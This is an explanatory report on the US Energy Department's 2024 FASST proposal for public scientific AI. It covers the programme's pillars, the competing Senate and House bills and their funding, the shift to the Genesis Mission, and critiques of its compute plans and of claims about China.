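# FASST: the US Energy Department's 2024 proposal for a public AI programme for science

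## What was FASST, and why did the Energy Department propose it?

Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST) was a programme that the US Department of Energy (DOE) proposed in May 2024. DOE wanted to build AI systems for scientific research, energy and national security at its own laboratories, using its supercomputers and data from its experiments. A Senate bill to authorise the programme never became law, and the Trump administration's Genesis Mission replaced FASST from late 2025.

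DOE works on much more than energy. It descends from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is still responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. DOE also funds 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. Contractors run most of them, and scientists from universities and companies use their particle accelerators, X-ray sources and lasers. The laboratories also have some of the world's fastest computers. In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, became the first computer in the public rankings to reach exascale, which is at least a billion billion calculations a second. Aurora, at Argonne near Chicago, reached that speed in 2024, and El Capitan was due at Lawrence Livermore in California later that year.

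### From the workshops to the announcement

The idea came from the laboratories. They held seven workshops on AI in 2019 and 2022, with well over a thousand participants, and *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023) reported on the 2022 round. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, had matured between the two rounds, and the laboratories had changed their minds about how DOE should respond. In 2019 it seemed enough to let individual research groups adopt AI as they saw fit. By 2023 Carter and colleagues thought that this would limit DOE to small advances. They called for campaigns on the scale of the Exascale Computing Project, the effort of more than 1,000 people behind Frontier and Aurora. In each campaign, hundreds of people would gather data, train large models for one area and test them. All six lead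 authors held senior posts at laboratories that stood to receive the money, so the document is a funding pitch as well as a research agenda, but it explains the science in far more detail than DOE's later announcements.

The name FASST was in use by September 2023, when the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on AI. Deputy Secretary David Turk presented DOE's vision there (Turk, 2023), and senators discussed building on the $1.8 billion exascale programme (Rev, 2023). In a statement to the committee on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, Kaushik (2023) endorsed FASST by name and described it as a programme costing several billion dollars a year.

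DOE publicly launched FASST on 7 May 2024, at an AI exhibition in Washington. Turk asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT, except that "it speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*. He gave few details. A few weeks later, Rick Stevens, who heads computing at Argonne and had co-written the 2023 report, described the plan more fully to a DOE advisory committee. *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), from the American Institute of Physics, reports that he outlined 11 possible models, for subjects from particle physics to the electricity grid, and perhaps another to combine their output for research across disciplines.

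The Department of Energy (DOE) published a roadmap for FASST on 16 July 2024. DOE's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stated the aim of building the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems with universities and companies. On 12 September, DOE issued a request for information, a formal notice in which an agency asks for public comments before it designs a programme. DOE's *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) set a deadline of 11 November. In December, DOE reopened comments until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). By the new deadline, the administration that had proposed FASST had left office.

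FASST stayed at the design stage during these months. In slides for another advisory committee in late September, the Department of Energy (2024) still called it "a proposed initiative". The laboratories were already doing AI research, and President Biden had ordered the department to do more of it in his executive order on AI of late 2023. But, as Stevens pointed out, the department could use only money that Congress had already provided.

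### The four pillars

DOE divided the plan into four pillars: AI-ready data, computing, trustworthy models, and applications. Both the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) and the trade news site ExecutiveGov list them. The order matters because each pillar supplies what the next one needs.

AI-ready data is data that has been cleaned, labelled and formatted so that a model can learn from it. Most of the data from DOE's instruments isn't AI-ready. Carter and colleagues described hundreds of data types, arriving at very different speeds and in very different amounts. The amount of data was also about to grow. An upgrade to the Advanced Photon Source, Argonne's big X-ray machine, was expected to make its beams 500 times brighter, so that measurements which had taken days or weeks would take minutes or hours. Other fields have too little data. For example, researchers have studied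 only a small fraction of possible materials, by experiment or by calculation. The plan was to fill such gaps with simulated data.

Simulation and training both need supercomputers. Carter and colleagues estimated that the initial training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, had taken months of dedicated time on an exascale machine. Stevens thought the FASST models could "completely consume" both exascale computers that serve DOE's civilian science. Other researchers need those machines, so DOE would have to build more, and the roadmap promised that the new ones would be much more energy-efficient. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge told senators that many forecasters expected AI data centres to approach a tenth of US energy demand by 2030.

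The laboratories would use the data and computers to train models, many of them foundation models, which learn from broad data and which users can adapt to many tasks. Helena Fu, who directed DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told Axios that these would work with the "language" of biology, chemistry or physics, and would not necessarily resemble the language models that write essays and recommend holidays. The 2023 report also discusses surrogate models at length. A surrogate learns to imitate a slow simulation from its results, and then gives approximately the same answers much faster. Researchers had already built one for a program that simulates the hot gas, or plasma, in a fusion reactor, and it ran more than 5,000 times faster than the original. At that speed, an operator could hope to predict a dangerous disturbance in the plasma in time to prevent it.

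The last pillar was applying these models to DOE's own problems in batteries, the grid, fusion and weapons. The weapons cases are among the most concrete. Carter and colleagues reported that a major programme to refurbish a nuclear weapon runs an average of three and a half years behind its original schedule. They wanted to train a model on the whole archive of past designs, tests and production records. Engineers would give it a new set of requirements, and it would propose a detailed design for specialists to check and revise.

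Applications were also supposed to supply data for the first pillar. In the laboratories' plan, models would direct robots that carry out experiments, and the results would be added to the training data. If a model had too few examples, it could direct experiments to produce the missing ones. Axios also listed automated laboratories among the ways FASST would produce data.

### One example, from data to experiment

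Fusion reactors need materials that can survive next to hot plasma, and Carter and colleagues named this as one of the problems that AI might help solve faster. The following rough outline of how the work would go combines what they wrote in several chapters.

The laboratory starts with quantum-mechanical calculations, which can accurately predict how small groups of atoms behave but not how a finished piece of metal will, because properties such as strength emerge at much larger scales. Researchers therefore combine the calculations with measurements of real samples and train a model to estimate a material's properties from its composition and how it was processed, a step called property inference.

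In inverse design, the researchers then specify the properties they want, and a search program looks for compositions that would have them, using the model to assess each candidate quickly. The search can also account for other preferences, such as avoiding rare elements or keeping the material easy to manufacture. Robots make the most promising candidates, and instruments test them. The results are used to correct the model, which helps to choose the next batch. Carter and colleagues hoped that an exascale machine could explore the possibilities in days or weeks instead of many months.

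Parts of this already existed. Besides the fusion surrogate, a robot called Adam had worked out the functions of yeast genes, and several groups had robots searching for new materials. DOE and Microsoft had used AI to develop a battery material with 70% less lithium, which Axios described as a proof of concept. But the authors acknowledged gaps. Inverse design in materials research usually dealt with one property at a time, while a usable alloy has to satisfy many. Models were often inaccurate where training data were scarce, as they tend to be in a search for something new. Laboratory robots ran on each manufacturer's proprietary software, which the authors compared to computing in the 1960s and 1970s. A fast surrogate also doesn't speed up the furnace or the X-ray beam. The full loop was a reasonable research goal, but in 2023 it did not yet exist.

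### Why DOE thought it should do this

Jennifer Granholm, the Energy Secretary, argued that DOE in particular should build AI for science because it already looked after the country's advanced supercomputers and research facilities, and that FASST would add a national capability in AI to that role. Her officials and the laboratories' leaders gave more specific reasons, many of them at a hearing on 12 September 2024. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources published the hearing record as *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025).

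Fu told the senators that DOE generates more scientific data, classified and unclassified, than anyone else. This argument is very strong for classified data, because a company cannot collect weapons records from the internet and few institutions could lawfully train a model on them. It is weaker than it sounds for unclassified data, because DOE can't necessarily train a model on the data it has. Stevens himself said that DOE would have to reorganise its vast stores first.

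The department's computers were also an asset, though they would soon be outdated. Carter and colleagues expected that by late 2023 Frontier and Aurora would together have nearly five times the capacity of the system OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. But Aurora did not reach exascale speed until 2024, and the comparison did not account for whatever system OpenAI would use next. Gleason gave a better example of what the hardware could do for AI. Oak Ridge had worked with Microsoft and the chip maker AMD on software that could train a model with a trillion parameters on Frontier. (Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) DOE also claims some credit for the chips now used to train AI, though that claim is open to dispute.

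The laboratories also had, by DOE's count, 40,000 scientists, including physicists, chemists and computer scientists used to working in large teams. That is a plausible advantage in judging whether a model's prediction about plasma makes sense. But Stevens estimated that FASST would require about 2,000 more staff, with around 100 people to develop and evaluate each model, and Carter and colleagues complained that industry was drawing AI researchers away from the laboratories.

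The strongest argument for public funding is that private companies would leave some of this work undone. Fu said that FASST would take on problems that the private sector "won't be investing in or can't invest in". Joe Manchin, the West Virginia senator who chaired the committee and co-sponsored the FASST bill, named nuclear security, genomics and advanced manufacturing as areas with no established commercial market for such work. Stevens said that the AI companies were interested in science but "can't afford to do it".

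These two claims justify public money for different lengths of time. If a discovery has large benefits that no seller can charge for, companies will underinvest in it however rich they become, so the case for public money is lasting. A case based only on companies' lack of budget ends once they have the money. DOE's own success stories make the distinction harder to draw, because it cited partnerships with Microsoft on batteries and with the drug company BridgeBio on cancer, and both fields have paying customers.

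DOE also argued that government needs its own experts to govern AI. The laboratories would learn how large models behave by building them, and could then judge models built by others. Kaushik added that they could assess models from countries beyond the reach of US regulators. NNSA had been evaluating commercial and open models since before the 2023 executive order, as Fu told the committee. This is good evidence that DOE had expertise worth using, but weaker evidence for FASST, because NNSA had done the work without it.

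### The China chart

The remaining argument for FASST concerned China. At the September hearing, Manchin read from a chart displayed behind him. He said China had "37 percent more capabilities and authenticity" in artificial intelligence than the United States "at 13". He gave figures of 31 to 15 in China's favour for advanced analytics and 34 to 15 in America's favour for quantum computing. He called the figures "scientifically proven" and wanted every member of Congress to see them.

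The contents list of the hearing record describes the chart as a ranking of countries by their percentage of quality research papers, so the figures did not measure capability. Manchin said his staff had used data on papers because the government distrusted China's spending figures. After rounding, the numbers match those in *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. The US State Department helped to pay for the study.

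Gaida and colleagues collected 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022 on 44 technologies. For each technology and year, they kept the most-cited 10% of papers. They divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors and assigned each share to the country where that author worked. The "37" is therefore the percentage share of credit, 36.6% before rounding, that researchers at Chinese institutions earned for the most-cited papers in one field.

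The field, whose full name is "AI algorithms and hardware accelerators", is also narrower than artificial intelligence as a whole. It was the smallest of the ten fields in its category. The table compares it with some others from the same study.

| Field | Most-cited papers, 2018–2022 | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 229 | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| Machine learning | 56,602 | 33.2% | 17.9% |
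| Advanced data analytics | 2,976 | 31.2% | 15.5% |
| Natural language processing | 4,539 | 23.6% | 25.7% |
| High performance computing | 1,424 | 25.6% | 29.3% |

On these figures, Manchin's headline gap comes to about 84 papers against 30 over five years. Machine learning is a much larger field and better represents AI as a whole. China led there too, but by a smaller ratio, a little under two to one. In natural language processing, the field closest to ChatGPT, the United States was slightly ahead.

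Such shares show where a country's researchers are putting their effort and whether their colleagues find the results useful, and Gaida and colleagues cited evidence that patents draw disproportionately on highly cited papers. The trend since then also supports Manchin's general worry. China led in 57 of 64 fields in ASPI's 2024 update, as Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research* reported. By the 2026 update it led in 69 of 74, now including natural language processing.

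But ASPI says the tracker measures the intensity of research, not a country's current level in a technology. Gaida and colleagues found, for example, that China published more than four times as much high-impact research on advanced aircraft engines as the United States, while reports persisted that Chinese-made engines were unreliable. The tracker leaves out classified work and whatever companies keep private, which in AI is a great deal. Researchers also tend to cite their compatriots, which inflates the score of any country that publishes a lot.

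FASST's own supporters gave evidence against reading the chart as a ranking of who led in AI. Stevens had said in the spring that American companies led the world in commercial AI. Kaushik testified at the September hearing that 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States.

Even read correctly, the chart did not make a direct case for FASST. A shortage of highly cited papers is a reason to fund research, but not necessarily at DOE laboratories, since universities write papers too. The United States already led in high performance computing, where Gaida and colleagues ranked four DOE laboratories among the world's top 20 institutions on one of their measures. Kaushik gave the committee more relevant evidence when he said that China's 13th five-year plan had named Argonne, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as examples of what China should build for itself. That suggests Beijing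 took the laboratories seriously as places for large, state-directed science, but neither the plan nor the chart showed whether they were the right places to build AI models.

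## What would it have cost, and did Congress pay for it?

A Senate bill would have let Congress spend up to $12 billion on FASST over five years. Congress did not pass the bill, and there is no record of an appropriation for FASST by name.

Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation sets up the programme and usually states the most that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation, normally passed once a year, provides the money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, and appropriators often provide less than the authorised sum, or nothing. Even if the Senate bill had become law, DOE could not have spent any of the $12 billion until Congress appropriated it.

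### The Senate bill

Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024) as S. 4664 on 10 July 2024, six days before DOE published its roadmap. The bill would have required DOE to set up FASST within 180 days, with components matching the four pillars, and would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years. One year's funding would have exceeded the $1.8 billion cost of the whole exascale programme. DOE's Office of Science, which runs most of the department's basic research, has a total budget of about $8 billion a year.

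The bill assigned only a small part of the total. It required DOE to choose national laboratories, by competition, to run at least eight AI research centres, and to give each centre at least $30 million a year, or at least $240 million a year in all. At least 10% of whatever Congress appropriated had to go to education and training, which would be another $240 million if Congress appropriated the full sum. Together the two minimums come to $480 million, a fifth of the yearly total, but the combined minimum could be lower because money that a centre spent on training could arguably have counted towards both. The bill also required DOE to hire and train at least 500 researchers, but set no separate sum for them.

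That left $1.92 billion a year for DOE and the appropriators to divide among datasets, supercomputers, models and everything else. The bill required a strategic plan stating the programme's "resource needs", but DOE would have written it after Congress set the ceiling. The bill contained no costing for the $2.4 billion, so the figure doesn't appear to have been based on a cost estimate.

A rough calculation suggests that the sum was plausible for the laboratories' plans. If each of the 2,000 extra staff in Stevens's estimate cost $400,000 a year including overheads (an assumption, not DOE's figure), they would cost $800 million, a third of the total. New supercomputers could easily have used much of the rest. But the bill required only a quarter of the staff that Stevens wanted, and did not specify how many computers DOE should buy. It also allowed the centres to run for up to seven years,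 with a possible five-year renewal, although the authorisation lasted only five years.

### A much cheaper House bill

Representatives Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a House bill, H.R. 9671, on 18 September 2024. The *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) authorised $300 million for each fiscal year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate bill's yearly sum. The House bill's total was $1.8 billion over six years, compared with $12 billion over five in the Senate bill.

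The House bill does not mention FASST. According to Nextgov's *House bill looks to expand Energy’s AI research and development* (2024), it would have expanded an AI research programme that Congress had created at DOE through the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. It shared many tasks with the Senate bill, including curating datasets, upgrading computers and building "best-in-class" AI systems. But it would have required DOE to support only two research institutes, and let it choose whether to hire more researchers. Universities, companies and state agencies could have competed with the national laboratories for research money.

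The House Science Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 25 September, with three amendments. Its *Full Committee Markup* describes two, which concerned energy supply and data centres. It lists the third, from Williams, only as a "manager's amendment" (a package of changes from a bill's manager), so it is unclear whether the committee kept the $300 million.

### The Senate committee removes the money

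On 21 November 2024 the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources sent S. 4664 to the full Senate with a completely new text. The revised bill still required DOE to set up FASST, open at least eight centres and hire at least 500 researchers, but it dropped the $2.4 billion a year, the minimum for each centre and the share for training. It authorised money only for reviewing foreign visitors to the laboratories, allowing "such sums as may be necessary".

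| | Senate bill, July 2024 | House bill, September 2024 | Senate bill, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised for AI research | $2.4 billion a year for five years | $300 million a year for six years | No stated sum |
| Centres or institutes | At least eight | At least two | At least eight |
| Minimum for each | $30 million a year | None | None |
| Share for training | At least 10% | None | None |
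| New researchers | At least 500 | Optional | At least 500 |

There is no public explanation for the change. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a log of the bill's progress, records that the committee reported it "without written report", which is where a committee would normally explain its amendments. Manchin and Murkowski offered the U.S. Senate substitute themselves, so opponents did not simply outvote them. Their reasons can only be guessed at, but they may have dropped the price to win support in the last weeks of the session. The substitute also told DOE to consider "leveraging existing resources from public and private sectors", which fits a programme that expected little new money.

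Congress could still have chosen an amount for FASST under the new text, but DOE would have had eight centres to open and no funding figure to hold appropriators to.

Neither version became law, so both lapsed when the two-year Congress ended on 3 January 2025. S. 4664 never reached a vote of the full Senate. The House bill got no further than committee approval, according to FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in Georgetown University's tracker of AI legislation, correctly marks S. 4664 as defunct. Some other pages are wrong about this, including Werner's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation* (2024), whose March 2026 update describes the bill as still moving through Congress.

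The closest thing to a successor is the GENESIS Act, which would write President Trump's Genesis Mission into law, according to Capitol Releases. Representative Mike Kennedy introduced it after Trump founded the mission. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and the mission's director, was still asking Congress for such a law in 2026.

### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

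FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The laboratories continued their AI research using their existing budgets.

Congress provided new money in July 2025 through the tax and spending law that Republicans called the One Big Beautiful Bill (Public Law 119-21). Section 50404 appropriated $150 million for AI partnerships between the national laboratories and companies, as Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025) notes. IFP counts another $115 million in the same law for NNSA. Unlike the 2024 bills, the law provided money that DOE could spend. But the funding was a one-off, and the total of $265 million was about a ninth of what the original Senate bill would have authorised for a single year.

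Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, aiming to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The plan closely resembles FASST. Researchers would use a shared platform of DOE's data, supercomputers, AI models and automated laboratories to work on a list of national challenges. But an executive order cannot appropriate money. The mission had no defined budget when it began (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, describes it as "a redirection of DOE resources" that "did not launch with additional funding".

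DOE made its first awards, totaling $320 million, in December 2025. AIP reported that most of the money went to the national laboratories, and IFP says it was for developing the platform. In March 2026 DOE invited applications for about $293 million more, which Lockwood also says was not new investment. In July it announced that it had chosen 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. The projects involve 16 of the 17 national laboratories, 142 universities and 157 companies, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

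Most of these 278 projects are small. AIP puts DOE's contribution at over $250 million and says that the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI and nuclear energy, is about a fifth of the total. The total is therefore roughly $300 million, or about $1 million a project on average. Even the largest award is only $20 million a year, less than the original Senate bill would have guaranteed to each of its eight centres. A few of the projects may grow into the large campaigns that the laboratories proposed in 2023, but a typical award pays for a small research team.

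### What the $5 billion consists of

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), published on the same day as the awards, makes the programme sound much larger. It reports "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" from over 15 agencies. These include research awards, future funding calls, datasets and the use of facilities, but the announcement gives no breakdown.

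The $5 billion covers the whole government, so if AIP's figures are correct, Skinner (2026) was wrong to write that the 278 projects would share up to that amount. The table below gives the amounts that individual agencies announced. The figures come from AIP, from Skinner for the National Science Foundation (NSF), and from the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

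| Agency | Amount | Period or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | Over $250 million | The 278 projects |
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NSF | $400 million | Cloud laboratories, which scientists operate remotely, over four years |
| NSF | $183 million | Data centres and datasets |
| NASA | Over $100 million | An estimate for "the next few years" |
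| Interior | About $110 million | Data and research from fiscal 2025 and 2026 |

Together, these come to about $2.5 billion, or half the total if all of them count towards it. More than half of the $2.5 billion is the Defense Department's figure for fiscal 2027, and Congress had not yet passed a budget for that year when the department announced the figure.

Some of the money is relabelled. Fiscal 2025 ended on 30 September 2025, almost two months before the Genesis Mission existed, so Interior cannot have spent that year's money because of it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would be drawn from NSF, NASA and other agencies. He also said that federal research funding as a whole was set to fall in 2027, as Kovac reported. An agency might still be doing something new with its share, but the $5 billion is mainly a count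 of what agencies plan to do with their budgets. It is not comparable to the $12 billion in the Senate bill, which was meant for one programme at one department.

Companies and other partners have also promised support. The Department of Energy (2026) announced commitments of over $800 million in July, and the total had reached $2.5 billion by November, much of it in computing time and access to models instead of cash.

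### Did Genesis take money from other research?

DOE's science budget stayed roughly level while the Genesis Mission grew. IFP says most of the money for DOE's own awards came from the department's regular appropriations, including funds for work the Office of Science was already supporting, or from the laboratories' discretionary research funds. The award totals support this, because the two rounds came to at least $570 million. Even if DOE had put all $265 million from the 2025 law into them, it would have needed at least $305 million from elsewhere.

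DOE might have given a group that already used AI to study fusion the same money as before under a new name, in which case nobody lost funding. Or it might have cut a project unrelated to AI to pay for an AI project. IFP mentions ongoing efforts, which suggests that at least some of the money was relabelled, but published totals don't separate relabelled money from money taken from other projects.

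Almeida (2026) says that DOE did make such cuts. His post, on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, says nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned in March 2026 that their programme budgets would fall by about a third that year. He blamed the Genesis Mission, because Congress had rejected a proposed 7% cut to the Office of Science. A vendor's blog is a poor source for such a specific claim, and it needs confirmation from the laboratories or DOE's budget documents. Others raised the issue too. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in a November interview with AIP, Gil "pushed back on reports" that his office was diverting research funds.

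Gil's denial and IFP's account can both be true if most of the money went to work that DOE was already funding. But in that case, much less of the Genesis Mission is new than the announcements suggest. DOE could best settle the matter by publishing what each award's money had paid for the year before.

Some researchers who want more money for AI also want more for other fields. In September 2026 the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents scientists in universities, companies and the laboratories, asked for at least $10 billion for the Office of Science in fiscal 2028. It listed $600 million more for a group of national missions that included Genesis, and $400 million more for foundational research. Its top recommendation was to increase funding for the physical sciences and other core fields.

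### The request for 2027

The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would have moved more money. It included $1.2 billion for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would support the Genesis Mission and build new supercomputers. But DOE's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* proposed cutting the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion. Across all the offices under Gil, the increase was only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. So almost all of the new office's money would have come from elsewhere in DOE, although some of it may have been for computing work that the Office of Science already did.

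Both chambers rejected the request for the new office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). House appropriators expressed support for the mission but asked for more detail on its costs and the infrastructure it needed (American Geophysical Union [AGU], 2026). In November the Senate's appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. That is about a fifth of the yearly sum in the original FASST bill and more than the $300 million in the House's bill.

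The request for detail was reasonable. IFP, which supports the Genesis Mission, argued that DOE had made more money hard to justify by choosing 26 different challenges and also building a general platform. The Manhattan Project, to which the administration liked to compare the mission, "had one goal, not 26". IFP advised DOE to choose a few goals with measurable results, and Congress to provide more money once DOE had a clear spending plan. By July the list of challenges had grown to 33, according to FedScoop.

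In late November 2026 Congress had still not passed the 2027 appropriations. DOE was running at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

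## Would it have duplicated the work of AI companies and other agencies?

FASST would have duplicated AI companies' work if DOE had used it to train very large general-purpose models. Smaller models trained on DOE's own scientific data would have overlapped with that work much less. The plans allowed for both kinds of model, and nobody specified how to divide the money between them.

### What counted as a foundation model

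The original U.S. Senate bill defined a foundation model as one that met five conditions. It had to learn from broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to become good at them. The bill separately defined "frontier AI" as the unexplored leading edge of research, including any model with more than a trillion parameters.

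These conditions fit a science programme badly. A model that predicts the strength of alloys might have 3 billion parameters, work only on alloys and pose no threat, so it would fail at least three of the five. The conditions would suit a regulator looking for dangerous models, and they closely follow the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to report on such models.

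DOE could still have built that model, because the bill also covered "other AI technologies". But the bill required "best-in-class" foundation models within three years, and it defined these as large and general, much like the ones companies were already selling.

DOE's plans also blurred this distinction. A FASST overview slide from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) lists news, law, history and the humanities as training data, alongside particle physics and fusion. A model that answers questions in English needs ordinary text to learn the language, but the more of it the model learns from, the more it resembles ChatGPT.

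### Why the difference matters for the budget

Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, made one of the sharpest criticisms of FASST in November 2024. He had left a DOE laboratory partly because he thought the department's supercomputing was drifting away from the technology industry, and by then he worked in AI infrastructure. He wrote in a personal capacity and did not name his employer, but companies in his industry stood to gain from much of his advice.

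Lockwood wrote in *FASST will be DOE's opportunity to adapt, align, or* that DOE's experts talked about trillion-parameter models for science and then cited papers on much smaller ones as evidence that the idea worked. Those models had a few billion parameters, and researchers could train them in a couple of hours. He wanted DOE to say which kind it meant, because "the two have little overlap".

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the amount of training data. Lockwood's example was Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It took 54 days to train on a machine he estimated to be about as fast as an exascale computer. A model with 4 billion parameters would therefore have taken about 13 hours on the same machine with the same data. Scientific models often use much less data, so training one in a couple of hours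 is plausible.

Lockwood estimated that Frontier would have needed at least three to six months of uninterrupted use to train Llama 3.1, and at least twice as long for a trillion-parameter model. Nobody else could have used Frontier during that time. A programme to build such models would therefore have to spend heavily on new supercomputers, and keep buying more to match the companies. A programme of small models could mostly use DOE's existing computers and spend its money on cleaning data, hiring scientists and testing predictions. The House bill's $300 million a year might have paid for much of that.

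Lockwood thought the large models would be a waste. He argued that research had shown specialised language models do worse than larger general ones, so DOE could simply wait for industry's next model. He was more hopeful about small models, where DOE's data would be its greatest asset. He suggested distillation, in which a company's large model generates examples and DOE uses them to train a small model on its own computers.

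This argument is strong for models that work with text, such as an assistant that answers questions about chemistry papers. It is much weaker for a surrogate model of a fusion plasma, which learns from simulation output, and it does not cover classified weapons records.

### Could DOE have kept up with industry?

Lockwood also argued that DOE had lost its influence over the hardware. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had disclosed that four customers accounted for almost half of its revenue in one quarter, when that revenue was about $30 billion. Those four spent more in three months than the Senate bill would have authorised for FASST in five years. They may not all have been AI companies, because some of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that resell its chips inside servers. But the demand for the chips was still overwhelmingly commercial, so Nvidia had little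 reason to design them around DOE's needs.

Industry was also building supercomputers faster. Oak Ridge took four years to get from Summit, its previous flagship, to Frontier, while Microsoft made a similar jump in less than two. Nvidia and Elon Musk's company xAI took less than three weeks to get from the first rack of an exascale machine to the first job running on it. That figure overstates industry's speed because it excludes planning and the construction of the building. Even so, a supercomputer that DOE specifies four years in advance is likely to be out of date for AI when it arrives.

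Lockwood concluded that DOE should follow industry's methods unless it could show a need to depart from them. For example, scientific simulations traditionally store each number in 64 bits, which gives about 16 significant digits. AI training often uses a 16-bit format that gives two or three, and chip makers have put much of their effort into making such calculations fast. He wanted FASST to start by finding out what scientists could do with 16 bits. He also wanted DOE to buy computers with fewer reviews, accept more failures, and let AI experts from outside government help decide which projects got computing time.

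Much of this is sensible for training models. It is riskier for the simulations that supply the training data, because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. A public agency also has reasons that a start-up doesn't have for reviewing large purchases. Lockwood accepted that some scientific needs were different, and suggested that DOE join with other buyers to create a market that would meet those needs.

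DOE's software project with AMD and Microsoft showed that the department had some ability to work at the largest scale. Splitting a trillion-parameter model across thousands of chips is a real achievement, but training one well requires months of computing time. The project also depended on the two companies.

DOE has since moved towards Lockwood's position. In October 2025 it announced two AMD supercomputers for Oak Ridge and promised to build one of them, Lux, at "record speeds" through a new kind of partnership (Department of Energy, 2025). According to Cherney's *AMD to Build 2 Supercomputers for DOE Fusion Power Quest*, DOE would house the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both would share the computing power. NVIDIA announced seven more systems for two DOE laboratories.

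### Did DOE help to create today's AI chips?

The Department of Energy (DOE) says that critical components of today's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train AI, came out of its early investments in supercomputing. The claim appears on its page *What is Super Intelligence?*, which was still online in November 2026.

Lockwood's counterexample was the tensor core, a circuit in Nvidia's GPUs that quickly multiplies blocks of low-precision numbers. These multiplications make up most of the computation in training a model. In 2018, Summit became the first flagship supercomputer with tensor cores. But Lockwood said that neither its launch press release nor the science that followed featured them, and he concluded that Summit had no influence on their invention.

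His evidence is poor. The Exascale Computing Project's *ORNL Launches Summit Supercomputer* (2018) advertised that Summit could do more than three billion billion "mixed precision" calculations a second. WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest* links this performance to the tensor cores. Scientists used these cores at once. Five of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, relied on them, according to *Modeling Deep Learning Accelerator Enabled GPUs* (2018). One of the two winning teams, from Berkeley Lab, Oak Ridge and Nvidia, had applied deep learning to climate data (Berkeley Lab, 2018).

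But none of this means that DOE invented tensor cores. According to an Oak Ridge scientist's slides, published by the Krell Institute, they met the growing needs of deep learning and data analytics, and Nvidia announced them in May 2017, a year before Summit's launch. eWeek's *IBM, Nvidia Get $325 Million to Build 2 Supercomputers* reported that DOE ordered Summit and a sister machine in 2014, when the Nvidia chip they would use was still two generations away. A large advance order may have encouraged Nvidia, but there is no sign that DOE asked for tensor cores. Lockwood was probably right about where they came from, though his evidence was weak.

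DOE has better evidence from its earlier work with companies. From 2012 it paid chip and computer companies to do research for exascale machines, as the Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* describes.

| Programme | Awarded | DOE funding | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | $62.5 million | Processors, memory and storage |
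| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | $25.4 million | Networks between processors |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | $99.2 million | Memory and server design |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | $10 million | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | Over $260 million | Turning designs into products |

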